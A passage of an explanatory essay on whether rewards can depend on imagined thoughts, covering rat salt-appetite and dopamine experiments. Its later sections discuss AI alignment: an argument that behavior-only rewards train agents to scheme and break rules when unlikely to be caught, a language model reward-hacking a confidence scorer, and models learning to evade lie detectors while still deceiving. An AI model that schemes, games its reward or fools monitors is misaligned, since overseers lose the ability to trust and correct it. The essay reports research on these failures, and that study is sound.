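$$0.5^3 \approx 0.13 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9^3 \approx 0.73.$$

Suppose an innate rule sets valence to −1 when a full rat expects to eat, but only if the bodily prediction is above 0.3. At the flap the rule applies, and the rat turns away. At the lever it doesn't apply, so valence equals the general prediction of 0.73 and the rat presses. Once the rat has eaten while full, its general predictor can learn that food is bad in that state. It then makes that prediction at the lever too, and the rat stops pressing.

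Independent evidence suggests that short delays matter. When a light goes off a few seconds before a shock, animals learn the connection much less well than when the light stays on until the shock. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the lever and sound were present until the salt arrived, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to another part of the cage and open a flap before they could drink.

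But "distance" here combines several things. A commenter on Byrnes's post distinguished the time before an outcome from the complexity of the thought that predicts it. A small predictor might respond only when salt is obviously on its way, while a larger one could respond to a plan with several steps. Byrnes also allows that different bodily predictions may behave differently, so the contrast between salt and thirst could be due to the needs as much as the delays. He doubts that this is the main reason, since he thinks the literature shows that rats also need incentive learning for salt.

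An experiment could separate the two main explanations. Hungry rats could learn to press a lever that squirts sugar water straight into their mouths, and then become thirsty. They should press more than before if the problem is the gap between action and reward, but not if instrumental actions always need incentive learning. Other rats could learn that when a lever slides out of the wall, salt will arrive twenty seconds after it goes back in. When these rats are short of salt, the Pavlovian account predicts that they will still run to the lever, while Byrnes's account predicts that they will show little interest.

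In January 2026 Byrnes admitted he had oversimplified. After Dickinson gagged on the watermelon, he might have had a bodily reaction, such as a churning stomach, just from thinking about eating it. So some bodily predictions must reach quite far, at least in people. Byrnes suggests the brain has several predictors of nausea, in the amygdala and the insula, and that the experience of gagging lets one set train another. He still thinks the general prediction reaches further. This may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a new experience could now extend the reach of a bodily prediction as well as change the general one.

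### How far could a query reach?

If animals had an unrestricted reward-query channel, they would succeed in all of these experiments. A thirsty rat that imagined drinking the sugar water would find the drink very good now, even if the rat had never drunk any while thirsty. The rats in Lopez and colleagues' second row would have pressed less as soon as they had plenty of water.

A channel that carried only some tastes and needs could explain why animals act on a new need for salt but not on new thirst. But it can't explain the flap, since the food and the need were the same at the flap and the lever. The channel would also have to cover only the near future. A planner might query the reward function about the next step and use learned values after that, as AlphaZero does when its search stops before the end of a game. A full rat at the flap would then find out that eating is bad, while at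 the lever it would see only that pressing leads toward a tray with a high learned value.

That explanation is incomplete, because the rats with the right experience did think further ahead. They chose between the lever and the chain according to which drink each produced and how good that drink had been when they drank it before in the same state. So a rat at the lever can apparently bring the sugar water to mind, yet it still judges the drink's value from memory. A planner with a query channel would have no obvious reason to rely on memory. Someone who believes in the channel has to add that it works only for outcomes that seem about to happen.

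The thought reader needs the same limit. If imagining sugar water at the lever had activated the reader as strongly as expecting a drink at the spout, an innate rule for thirst would have rewarded the thought and the rat would have pressed. The limit is easier to explain for a thought reader, though, because the taste doesn't come until some time after the rat thinks of sugar water at the lever. A reader that learns from such failures would come to respond weakly to that thought. In Byrnes's theory, each bodily predictor is also small, which could make it worse at recognising a plan with several steps.

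This result is also hard to explain with Reward Bases, if we apply it to lever pressing as well as Pavlovian cues. It would store how much water each action predicts, and thirst would raise the weight on that prediction, so the rats should have favoured the sugar-water lever immediately. The version where learning depends on need could explain why they didn't, because hungry rats with plenty of water might have learned nothing about the water from the lever. But it can't explain why drinking sugar water while thirsty, before they had ever seen the lever, helped them.

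The fading bodily prediction fits these results better than an unrestricted query does, but this is only limited evidence for it, because Byrnes added it after learning about the experiments.

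## Do imagined and inferred events change reward signals in the brain?

The experiments on thirst and salt measured what rats did, and several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Dopamine is the nearest thing to the reward signal itself that anyone can record. Dopamine recordings bear on whether dopamine depends on the state of the animal's body, whether it depends on what the animal has inferred without experiencing it, and whether merely imagining an event can produce a reward signal. Byrnes claims the last of these, and evidence for the first two would not be enough to establish it.

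### Why a burst of dopamine is ambiguous

The review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* concludes that dopamine neurons track violated expectations, not reward itself. A recording of these neurons is therefore an estimate of the reward prediction error $\delta$, which combines reward with learned value, so a burst at a cue could come from either.

If the reward for thoughts takes the form of potential-based shaping, even a perfect recording couldn't separate the two. Adding the shaping reward to the prediction error and regrouping the terms gives

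$$\delta = r + \gamma\,[V(s') + \Phi(s')] - [V(s) + \Phi(s)].$$

This is exactly the prediction error of an agent that gets no reward for thoughts and has learned values of $V + \Phi$. The two agents differ only in where their values came from, since learned values must come from past rewards and an innate potential need not. So a recording is most useful when the experimenters know enough about the animal's history to work out what its learned value should be.

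*Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* shows that an apparent confidence signal in mice making choices followed from the prediction error alone, since a mouse that is probably right can expect more reward. Earlier studies had proposed that dopamine signals an animal's confidence in addition to reward. One could similarly misread a dopamine burst that accompanies a thought, which might reflect what the thought leads the animal to expect rather than a reward for having the thought.

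### The taste of salt

In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen and colleagues gave six rats a fluorescent sensor that brightens when dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area are active, and read it through an optical fibre. Each trial began with a five-second tone. The rat's next lick started a pump, which delivered sugar solution on three-quarters of trials and salt solution on the rest, in random order. The salt solution was about 1.8%, a fifth of the strength used in the lever experiment. Each rat did the task twice: one day after an injection of furosemide, and one day after a harmless injection.

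In the normal state, dopamine activity rose when the rats drank sugar and fell below its resting level when they got salt. After depletion, salt produced large peaks, higher than those for sugar.

The fall below the resting level doesn't by itself show that salt was a punishment. If sugar is worth 1 and salt 0, the tone should make a rat expect 0.75, so salt gives an error of −0.75 even though it is neutral. The comparison between the two states is better evidence. A lower expectation after depletion could have raised the response to salt, but it would also have raised the response to sugar, which shrank a little, so the reward for tasting salt had most likely changed.

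Depletion alone didn't seem to make the neurons more active. Verharen and colleagues counted Fos in the midbrains of 10 depleted rats and 11 others and found no difference. The response to salt also depends on tasting it. Duriez and colleagues cite evidence that the response disappears when experimenters block the sodium channels on a depleted rat's tongue. This reward depends on the world and the body, and doesn't require thought.

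Dopamine may not be what makes the rats drink salt water. When the Verharen team temporarily silenced the nucleus accumbens in seven rats, the rats began fewer bouts of drinking salt water, though each bout lasted as long as before. Blocking only the dopamine receptors there, in six rats, didn't reduce how much salt water they drank, although it did reduce how much plain water they drank. The team concludes that the change in how much rats like salt must arise elsewhere in the brain. The salt water was freely available in these tests, so dopamine could still matter when a rat has to look for salt.

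### The first cue after depletion

The lever experiment depended on a cue rather than a taste, so the most important evidence for explaining it is how dopamine responds when a salt-depleted rat meets a cue for salt before tasting any. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016), in *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*, tested this by measuring rapid changes in dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Their experiment led van Swieten and Bogacz to make learning depend on need in their model.

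Sodium depletion changed the rats' dopamine response to the salt itself, regardless of their earlier experience. But dopamine rose at the cue only after the rats had extensive experience of salt while it was rewarding. After that, the response to the cue depended on whether the rats needed sodium.

This finding is a problem for nearly every account of the salt-starved rats. A thought reader or Reward Bases should produce a burst at the first cue, as should a reward-query channel if its answer enters the prediction error. The ordinary learner correctly predicts no burst, though it couldn't explain the rats' behaviour. If it stores a separate value for each combination of cue and bodily state, it can also explain why the response later came and went.

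The rats may have run to the lever without any such burst, just as they drink salt when their accumbens dopamine receptors are blocked. The 2009 recordings from the ventral pallidum, where neurons responded to a salt tone after a single night of depletion, make this fairly plausible. But the claim that reward depends on thought concerns the signal an animal learns from. If a rat can run to the lever without that signal, its running is no longer good evidence that the signal depends on thought.

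Dopamine adjusts faster to some other needs. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues let rats fill up on either food or sugar solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release quickly fell for the one they had filled up on. After they had filled up on food, it also rose for sugar. *need selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses* cites similar findings, in which hunger strengthens the response to food cues and thirst strengthens the response to water cues. But past experience of these states could explain the change, as it could for the rats that Robke's team tested.

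The obvious next step is to record dopamine in rats as they run to the salt lever for the first time. A dopamine burst before any salt arrived would suggest that Cone's result depended on the details of the training. If there were no burst, something other than the recorded signal would have to explain the instant change in behaviour.

### A sound that never came with milk

Dopamine can reflect some things an animal has worked out for itself. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, played pairs of sounds to 14 rats without any reward. Sound B followed sound A, and sound D followed sound C, twelve times each over two days. For about six days after that, B came with flavoured milk and D with nothing. The rats then heard A and C without B or D.

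An ordinary learner gives A a value of 0, because A was never followed by milk. An agent with a world model can combine the two lessons and infer that A leads to milk through B. If B is worth 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it gives A a value of 0.9.

The rats kept their heads in the food cup for longer during A than during C. Electrodes in the ventral tegmental area picked up 102 neurons in this test, and 52 of them had the firing pattern of dopamine neurons. Those 52 fired at the start of both sounds, but more strongly for A. The neurons that best distinguished B from D also tended to best distinguish A from C, with a correlation of 0.63.

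Another explanation is that the rats remembered A while hearing B and drinking milk, and so linked A to milk directly. Sadacca and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. A had come before B, and animals are generally poor at learning links in reverse order. The rats also heard B without A three times as often as they had heard the two together, which should have weakened the memory. And in an earlier experiment with the same design, silencing the orbitofrontal cortex during the test abolished the rats' response to A but not to B, as expected if the rats had to work out A's value at that moment. These are good reasons, but thoughts would play a role even if the rival explanation were right, because the milk would be raising the value of a sound that was only in the rat's memory.

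Either way, the experiment shows that inferred value can enter the prediction error, but it doesn't show a change in reward. The rats already knew that milk was good and had to infer the connection between A and milk. The salt-starved rats, by contrast, knew that the lever led to salt but had never found salt good.

Sadacca and colleagues point out that their result seems to conflict with Cone's, which was published shortly before. They suggest that dopamine neuron firing and dopamine release in the accumbens may follow different dynamics, or that the accumbens gets different information from other areas. The two results may also be compatible, since dopamine neurons might use connections that an animal has inferred but still depend on experience for the value of an outcome in a new bodily state. That would also fit the need for incentive learning in the thirst experiments.

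### The bet not made

In people, dopamine seems to respond to rewards that would have followed a different choice. *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals* (Kishida et al., 2016) measured dopamine in 17 people with Parkinson's disease as they played a betting game. On each turn, the player bet between none and all of their money on a market. The market price then rose or fell, and the player gained or lost accordingly.

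Dopamine followed a combination of the ordinary prediction error and a *counterfactual* error, rather than the prediction error alone. The counterfactual error measures how much better or worse the outcome could have been. Suppose a player with 100 points bets 20 of them and the price rises by a tenth. The player gains 2 points, but would have gained 10 by betting everything. If the player expected to break even, and the missed 8 points count against the gain, the total is −6, so dopamine could fall after a win. If the price falls by a tenth instead, the player loses 2 points but avoids losing another 8, so dopamine could rise after a loss.

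This signal depends on the missed 8 points, which were a possible gain that never happened, not a prediction of a future one. But the players didn't have to picture that gain, since they could use the change in price to work out what any other bet would have earned. The measurement also can't distinguish a reward function that punishes regret from a prediction error with an extra term.

It isn't clear whether the finding generalizes, because Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons. Kishida's team suggests that healthy dopamine neurons may always behave this way, or that the counterfactual part may come from an unidentified kind of dopamine neuron. *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* suggests instead that this part comes from a partner system that predicts unpleasant events and whose activity is nearly the mirror image of reward prediction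 errors.

### Learning from imagined encounters

The most direct study of imagination is *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether people learn from events that they only imagine. Earlier experiments, some by team member Roland Benoit, had found that imagining a chance meeting with a loved one in a place changes how much people like that place.

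The new study scanned the brains of 49 people. Each person listed acquaintances, and the experimenters picked some whom that person neither liked nor disliked much. On each of 96 trials, participants chose one of two acquaintances and then spent eight seconds imagining a scene with that person, described in a sentence on the screen. The scene could be pleasant, such as the acquaintance wishing them a happy birthday, or unpleasant, such as the acquaintance returning their bicycle broken. The scenes were pleasant 80% of the time for two of the acquaintances and 30% of the time for two others. After each scene, participants rated how pleasant it had been to imagine.

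They came to choose the first pair more often, and by the end they also liked them more. Their liking for the second pair didn't change. The size of the two effects went together, with a correlation of 0.40. A simple learning rule fitted the choices better than the alternatives the team tried:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q),$$

where $Q$ is the value of the chosen acquaintance, $\alpha$ the learning rate, and $r$ is 1 if the participant found the scene pleasant and 0 otherwise. Values start at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, one pleasant scene raises an acquaintance to 0.6, and an unpleasant one then lowers them to 0.48. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, rose and fell with the error $r - Q$.

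The choices are weak evidence of reward because participants were trying to pick the person more likely to give them a pleasant scene, which they could do well by keeping track of which names came with nice sentences. The change in liking is stronger evidence, since the task didn't require it. It is also hard to explain if the brain fully cancels the reward for a thought when the thought ends.

Reading that an acquaintance remembers your birthday may be pleasant even if you don't imagine the scene, and the study had no group that only read the sentences. The team reports two results that make it more likely that imagining contributed to the effect, though a reading-only group would have been a better test. First, participants imagined scenes more vividly with the acquaintances they came to like more, judging by a pattern of brain activity that earlier research had linked to vivid thoughts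 about the future. Second, the striatal activity fitted a response that lasted the full eight seconds better than a brief response to the sentence.

Even if imagining did cause the striatal activity, $r$ in the equation might not be a reward in the sense that Byrnes needs. It comes from the participants' ratings, and people have learned from past birthdays that good wishes are pleasant. A learned value for the imagined scene, or a learned copy of the reward function, could produce the same ratings and errors. The rule has no term for future reward, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. The striatal activity also may not have been due to dopamine, because the scanner measures oxygen in the blood and, as Kishida and colleagues point out, such measurements can't identify the action of any particular chemical.

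Dabas and colleagues do give fairly good evidence of a change in learned value that follows something like a prediction error, with no real encounter to cause it. A test for an innate reward would have to ask people to imagine an outcome they had never found good, while they are in a bodily state that makes it good.

### Thirty imaginary sweets

Imagining something can also make people want it less. In *Thought for Food*, Morewedge, Huh and Vosgerau (2010) asked 51 people to imagine 33 small actions one after another. Some imagined eating 30 M&Ms and putting 3 coins in a laundry machine, others imagined 3 M&Ms and 30 coins, and the rest imagined 33 coins. Everyone then got a bowl of real M&Ms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Imagine each bite, and maybe you'll eat less*, those who had imagined eating 30 ate 47% less than those who had imagined 3, and 46% less than those who had imagined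 none.

Imagining eating cheese reduced how much cheese people ate, but imagining eating M&Ms didn't, so the participants weren't just feeling full. In another experiment, 80 people could click on a picture to earn points for cheese, and each point took more clicks than the one before. National Geographic's *Curb those food cravings by imagining yourself eating lots of food* reports that those who had imagined eating 30 cubes gave up sooner than the others. They still rated cheese as highly as everyone else, so they seem to have wanted it less without liking it any less.

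The effect is not very reliable. Colin Camerer's group replicated one of the experiments in 2018 ($p = 0.0006$). But in *Effects of Imagined Consumption and Simulated Eating Movements on Food Intake*, people who imagined eating 15 mouthfuls of chocolate pudding ate more pudding than people who imagined 3. In *Mental imagery interventions reduce subsequent food intake*, which used gummy bears, the effect appeared only in people whose self-control had not been depleted. In *Think Yourself Slim* (Andersen, Byrne and Wang, 2022), 300 people at a food festival imagined eating chocolate, ate it, or did a control task, 30 times. Imagined eating generally had no more effect on their desire for chocolate than the control task did, but real eating had a clear effect. A 2026 attempt to replicate a related finding from *Changing the influence of portion size on consumer behavior via imagined consumption*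 (2017) also failed.

If the effect is real, thoughts can change how much a particular food attracts someone. Morewedge and colleagues attribute it to habituation, the weakening of a response through repetition, which also happens with real food. The reward for eating doesn't seem to change, because liking stayed the same, but without brain recordings we can't examine prediction errors.

Another possible explanation is a thought reader, whose response to the thought of sweets should weaken when someone imagines thirty of them without tasting any. Real sweets would still taste as good as ever. Eating a few afterwards should therefore retrain the thought reader and restore some of the wanting, whereas if habituation were the cause, eating them should reduce the wanting further.

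## What happens when an artificial agent is rewarded for its internal states?

Byrnes took up the salt experiment because of *inner alignment*, the problem of getting an artificial agent to make plans that pursue the goal its designers intended. (Choosing a good goal is *outer alignment*.) An engineer can train an agent in thousands of situations and still not know what it will try to do in a new one. The rats seemed to have overcome a small version of this problem. Seeking salt when short of it is a useful goal for a rat, and these rats apparently had that goal before they had ever been short of salt.

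One commenter on the 2020 post didn't find this remarkable, since babies look for a nipple before they have ever fed. Byrnes guessed that newborns follow fixed cues of smell and touch. A lever that signals salt water is different, because rats' ancestors never encountered one. But the example is much less interesting if the rats had learned about salt from earlier meals, which Byrnes now accepts is possible.

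### What did evolution want?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, objected to Byrnes's description of the genome as "trying" to install a goal and succeeding. Natural selection favoured genomes only for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well an animal's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Rats evolved complicated machinery that, among other things, makes imagined salt attractive when sodium is low, but they have no concept of fitness.

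From the designer's side, that is a failure of inner alignment. Selection pushed very hard for one simple thing and produced animals that care about many other things. Yudkowsky added that "seek salt when short of it" sounds simple to us only because we have similar machinery and understand rats by empathy. He thought forgetting this could lead to human extinction, since engineers who select an AI for high scores might likewise get an agent that doesn't care about the score.

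Byrnes replied that they had different designers in mind. *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (Byrnes, 2020) had already distinguished two ways of building an agent. In the first, an outer process searches through possible programs, scores each and keeps the best. The winning program may itself plan and pursue goals that nobody chose directly. Evolution is an outer process of this kind, and the whole brain is the program it produced. In the second, engineers write the learning program themselves and run it for one long lifetime, while another program monitors it and sends rewards. Byrnes thinks innate circuits steer the cortex this way. An engineer who writes the reward rule is then in the position of the rat's genome, which contains a rule about salt but none about fitness.

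He expects engineers to prefer steering, partly because evolution needs a whole lifetime to score each candidate. The engineers would still have trouble writing the goal directly into the program, because an agent meant to make paperclips has no concept of a paperclip when it starts.

This reply clears up the disagreement about "trying", but Yudkowsky's warning still applies. A steered agent can also end up with goals that its reward rule doesn't favour. Byrnes's own example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because they foresee that they would come to want it. An alien who had designed the human brain so that people would take the drug would count this refusal as a failure.

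The person can escape the craving because it starts only after they take the drug, not when they think about it. Byrnes suggested that an artificial agent might be easier to steer than a person if the steering also responded to what the agent imagined.

The salt example may also be unusually easy, because a rat has a nerve that detects salt. No animal has one that detects fitness, and another commenter took the absence of any direct desire for fitness as evidence that even simple abstract goals are hard to install in a brain. Most of what engineers would want from an AI, such as honesty, looks more like fitness than like salt.

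### Rewarding the right thoughts

At the end of his 2020 account of the thought reader, Byrnes proposed an artificial version. A module would search an agent's internal activity for patterns that correlate with some labelled property of its inputs. It would then reward the agent for thinking about the right things, with the reward depending on changes in the thought so that daydreaming wouldn't be rewarded. Byrnes wrote that he didn't know whether this was a good idea.

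Suppose engineers label thousands of moments in a household robot's operation by whether someone nearby was in danger, and a reward module learns which of the robot's internal activity goes with danger. When the robot later considers carrying boiling water over a sleeping child, the same activity appears and the module penalises the plan before the robot moves. A reward for behaviour would come only after the accident. But if an alarm was ringing in most of the labelled cases of danger, the module may have learned to recognise the thought of an alarm rather than danger.

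Adam Gleave, who had argued with Byrnes about planners, said the closest thing he could think of in machine learning was a penalty based on a network's weights or, occasionally, its internal activity, which he considered very crude by comparison. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thought the proposal was basically a form of *relaxed adversarial training*, his preferred approach to inner alignment.

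Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. Some inputs are impossible to produce beforehand, such as convincing evidence that the model's makers can no longer stop it. Relaxed adversarial training only requires a description of such a situation. An overseer then inspects the model's internals to estimate what it would do there, and training penalises the model if the overseer expects it to misbehave.

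Both methods assess an agent's internals instead of waiting for it to act. Relaxed adversarial training searches for dangerous situations, while Byrnes's module can only respond to thoughts the agent happens to have. The module therefore can't penalise a robot that has never considered harming anyone but would harm someone if the chance arose.

### Breaking rules and getting caught

Byrnes returned to the subject in 2025, asking what goes wrong when reward ignores thoughts. In February he wrote in *Self-dialogue* (2025) that he had long felt confused about this. By July he had a much shorter argument, *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (2025).

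He calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world. A video game score is behaviorist, and so is the usual reward for a chatbot, where one model scores another's answer. An agent *schemes* if it acts cooperative while looking for a chance to do something its designers would be horrified by, such as copying itself onto the internet to gather money and power.

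The argument is that a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught lying. Let breaking a rule bring an agent 1 unit of reward and getting caught cost it 10. If $p$ is the chance of getting caught, breaking the rule is worth

$$1 - 10p.$$

When inspectors check half the time, the expected reward for disobeying is −4, so the agent does better to obey. When they check 2% of the time, the expected reward is 0.8. An agent that always obeys gets 0 in both cases, so training favours one that can tell them apart. Raising the penalty to 100 makes the expected reward negative in the 2% case too, but disobeying still earns 0.5 on average when the chance of being caught is 0.5%. Byrnes expects an agent that has learned to disobey in small ways when it is unlikely to be caught to do the same in large ways.

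Engineers could set traps, offering the agent fake chances to misbehave and penalising it for taking them. Byrnes compares this with punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. The prisoner learns that those attempts were bad ones but still wants to get out, so nobody would expect him to stay in his cell if a riot later left the gates open and the guards gone.

Byrnes doubts that simplicity would lead an agent to settle on "follow the rules" over "follow the rules unless nobody will find out", since game-playing programs easily learn rules with exceptions, such as "the ghosts in *Pac-Man* are dangerous except when they turn blue". Simplicity matters most when the evidence favours neither rule, but this agent has been rewarded for breaking the rules undetected.

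### How strong is the argument?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had hoped to use reward functions that get smarter along with the agent, for example by having other AI systems help check its work. Byrnes answered that the helpers would sometimes miss things. A commenter replied that they only had to be good enough that the agent couldn't *systematically* exploit them. The commenter also complained that Byrnes seemed to assume the hostile AI had no weaknesses and the helpful ones had many. Byrnes conceded some of this and revised the section, but maintained that his claim was about what the agent would want to do, whether or not it got the opportunity. Similarly, a child who enjoys climbing trees may want to go to space, and his parents will find it easier to keep him off a rocket than to stop him wanting to go.

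Another objection is that if training rewards an agent only for what happens within an hour, a plot that takes a year to succeed earns no reward. Byrnes thinks an agent that plans as people do wouldn't have this limit, and gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who is pursuing a thirty-year career plan. A different commenter expected the limit to disappear anyway, because the most valuable jobs for AI will take months or years.

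Byrnes was thinking mainly of such brain-like agents. In 2025 he thought language models got most of their abilities from imitating human text, and that training on human ratings was too weak to turn them into schemers. He was more worried about training on problems with checkable answers, which had already produced models that lied and cheated.

The argument is fairly convincing about the direction in which such rewards push an agent, but much weaker about how far. Byrnes's conclusion that these reward functions are "doomed" depends on both. An agent might get few chances in training to gain by breaking rules, or might generalise from them less than he expects.

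### Would a reward for thoughts be any better?

Byrnes's main reason for hope is the example of people. He imagines a supernatural being offering him a small gift in exchange for destroying a planet of happy aliens, so far away that nobody could ever find out. He would refuse because thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself, and that penalty doesn't depend on anyone finding out.

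In the example above, add a penalty of 5 that applies whenever a reader notices the *intention* to break a rule, which happens with probability $q$. Breaking the rule is now worth

$$1 - 10p - 5q.$$

If the reader detects nine intentions in ten, breaking a rule that nobody will ever check is worth 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. But if the agent learns to think in ways that the reader detects only one time in ten, the value rises to 0.5.

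A commenter made essentially this objection, that an agent can "get away with it" by fooling an internal reader just as it can by fooling an inspector. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that the pessimistic argument certainly applies to some rewards based on an agent's internal states, including curiosity. He said the post's main weakness was that it didn't explain how the argument fails for any others. This is a large gap, because the case for rewarding thoughts depends on that explanation.

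Byrnes's fullest attempt to fill this gap is *Reward Function Design* (2025), which treats social feelings as the model to copy. Someone who realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment gets a reward at that moment, though only their thoughts have changed. Byrnes suggests that people also reward themselves many times a day by imagining how they look to those they admire. This pride can make people behave well when alone, but they can also feel proud of mocking a stranger's clothes if their friends would approve.

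According to the post, rewarding thoughts also blurs the line between inner and outer alignment. When engineers reward behaviour, they can ask whether the reward favours the wrong acts and, separately, whether the agent has learned a different goal from the one the reward implies. If they instead reward the thought of a goal, a mistake in the reward is already a mistake about what the agent should want.

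In a companion piece, *We Need a Field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that a reinforcement learning textbook devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest of its 300 pages to how to maximise it. He wants researchers to look for reward functions that would make a powerful agent care about people, or to find out that none exist. He means agents that keep learning throughout their lives. According to Asterisk, his theory may have little to offer AI safety if language models reach general intelligence without working like brains. A commenter on the companion piece thought many of the same questions arise anyway, because companies train language models against long written specifications that another model interprets to produce the reward.

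### Paying a model to be sure of itself

Researchers have trained language models on rewards that come from inside the model because checking answers is expensive. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a model's own confidence as its only reward.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The reward, called *self-certainty*, measures how far these probabilities are from being all equal. For a vocabulary of $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the score at one position is

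$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log (N p_j),$$

and the reward is the average over the whole answer. With four possible tokens, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0. If it gives one token 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it scores 0.43. At 0.97 and 0.01 it scores 2.08. The formula doesn't include the right answer, so a confident mistake earns as much as a confident truth.

The model wrote seven solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. Training raised the probability of the more confident solutions and lowered that of the less confident ones, with a small penalty for differing from the original model. The table compares the results for a model with three billion parameters. Two other versions of it were trained the same way, except that one was rewarded for correct answers and the other for matching its own most common answer.

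| Reward in training | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | CRUXEval-O (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Own confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, rewarding confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers. It worked better in programming, which none of the three models had trained on. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the reward covers every step of a solution and so encourages explanations that the model itself can follow.

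Some of the improvement probably had little to do with reasoning. A smaller model at first produced mostly repetitive nonsense in the chat format and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. After training on its own confidence, it scored 71.1%. This training can't have taught it that much arithmetic, so most of the ability must have been there already, and the training made it usable.

Like a curiosity bonus, this reward does not depend on what the model is thinking about, so it only loosely resembles a reward for thinking of salt. But it shares the daydreaming problem, because the model can increase its reward without getting anything right.

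### When confidence stops helping

Zhao and colleagues ran into this problem when they measured confidence with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to add a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. The copy assigned very high confidence to the solved problem, which raised the average. Answers got much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model in training supplied the confidence scores itself. Zhao and colleagues concluded that using a scorer that changes along with the model prevents the exploitation.

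Later work suggests that it only postpones the problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared a range of rewards that a model generates for itself, including confidence and agreement among its own answers. Performance rose and then fell with every one of them. The timing of the collapse varied between methods and depended mostly on what the model already knew.

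He and colleagues explain the pattern by *sharpening*, in which training strengthens a model's existing preferences. Suppose a model faces ten problems, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. It chooses the right answer 60% of the time on six problems and 40% of the time on the other four, so on average it solves 3.6 + 1.6 = 5.2. If training makes the model always choose the answer it already prefers, without teaching it any mathematics, it solves 6. The same training takes a weaker model, which prefers the right answer on only four problems, from 4.8 to 4.

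*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) likewise finds, across several model families, that a model's initial reasoning ability largely determines whether such training works. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) states that the mismatch between confidence and correctness is worst in models that reason poorly, which are also the models with the most to learn.

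Researchers have looked for ways to delay the collapse. In *Two is Better than One* (2026), models trained on a single internal reward fell to 0.0%, while a combination of confidence and agreement, with an extra constraint to keep the model exploring, kept about 88.9% of its best performance. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026) replaces average confidence as the reward with a comparison of the confidence profiles of several answers to the same question. He et al. found that training on small sets of problems avoids the collapse, even when the model initially favors wrong answers to all of them. This makes internal rewards useful for brief training on a particular task.

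### Lie detectors

Confidence is easy to compute because every language model already produces those probabilities. Measuring honesty requires a trained reader, often a *probe*, which is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The simplest probe computes the same kind of weighted sum as the thought reader.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested what happens when a lie detector influences training. They built a set of about 65,000 examples that paired truthful answers with deceptive ones, and used the detector when deciding which answers training should favour. The model became honest in some conditions, but in others it learned to evade the detector and continued to deceive in over 85% of cases.

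A simple calculation shows how one procedure can produce both outcomes. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are truthful at first, 19% are lies that the detector catches, and 1% are lies that it misses. A truthful answer earns a reward of 1, a caught lie earns 0, and a missed lie earns 1.2 because raters like what it says. In each round of training, the frequency of each kind of answer grows in proportion to its reward. After one round, the caught lies have gone and 98.5% of answers are truthful, which looks like a success. But the ratio of missed lies to truthful answers grows by a fifth each round, and after 25 rounds the missed lies are more common.

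In the calculation, a model stays honest if it never tries a lie the detector would miss. Cundy and Gleave found that the result depended on how much the model explored, how many lies the detector caught, and how strongly training penalised moving away from the original model. The high rates of deception occurred when the model kept generating new answers during training. When it learned from a fixed collection of answers, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracy. Byrnes's general worry is therefore justified, but the outcome isn't inevitable.

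Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers might want to reward this text because it is the most readable evidence of what a model is considering, but doing so can change how the reasoning reads without changing what the model does. OpenAI states in *Towards Safety Cases for Frontier AI Training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought.

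### Who corrects the reader?

The tongue corrects a rat's thought reader when it wrongly predicts salt, and the rat can't talk its tongue into tasting any.

People train an honesty detector by correcting it, so they have to know which statements were lies. They can know this when they have asked a model to deceive in a test, or when they can look up the facts. They usually can't when a model misreports its own intentions, and those are the lies that matter most to Byrnes's argument. A detector trained on lies that people can identify may also work on lies about intentions, but nobody can count its mistakes there.

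Constant correction can also teach a reader to ignore whatever is only imagined. This would be a serious fault in a feeling like compassion, which has to work when the other person is out of sight. Byrnes proposes that the brain has a detector for the presence of other people, which learns from innate cues such as faces and voices. It stops learning when nobody is there but still responds to thoughts about people. Someone whose friend is away therefore doesn't slowly learn that the friend's suffering is unimportant.

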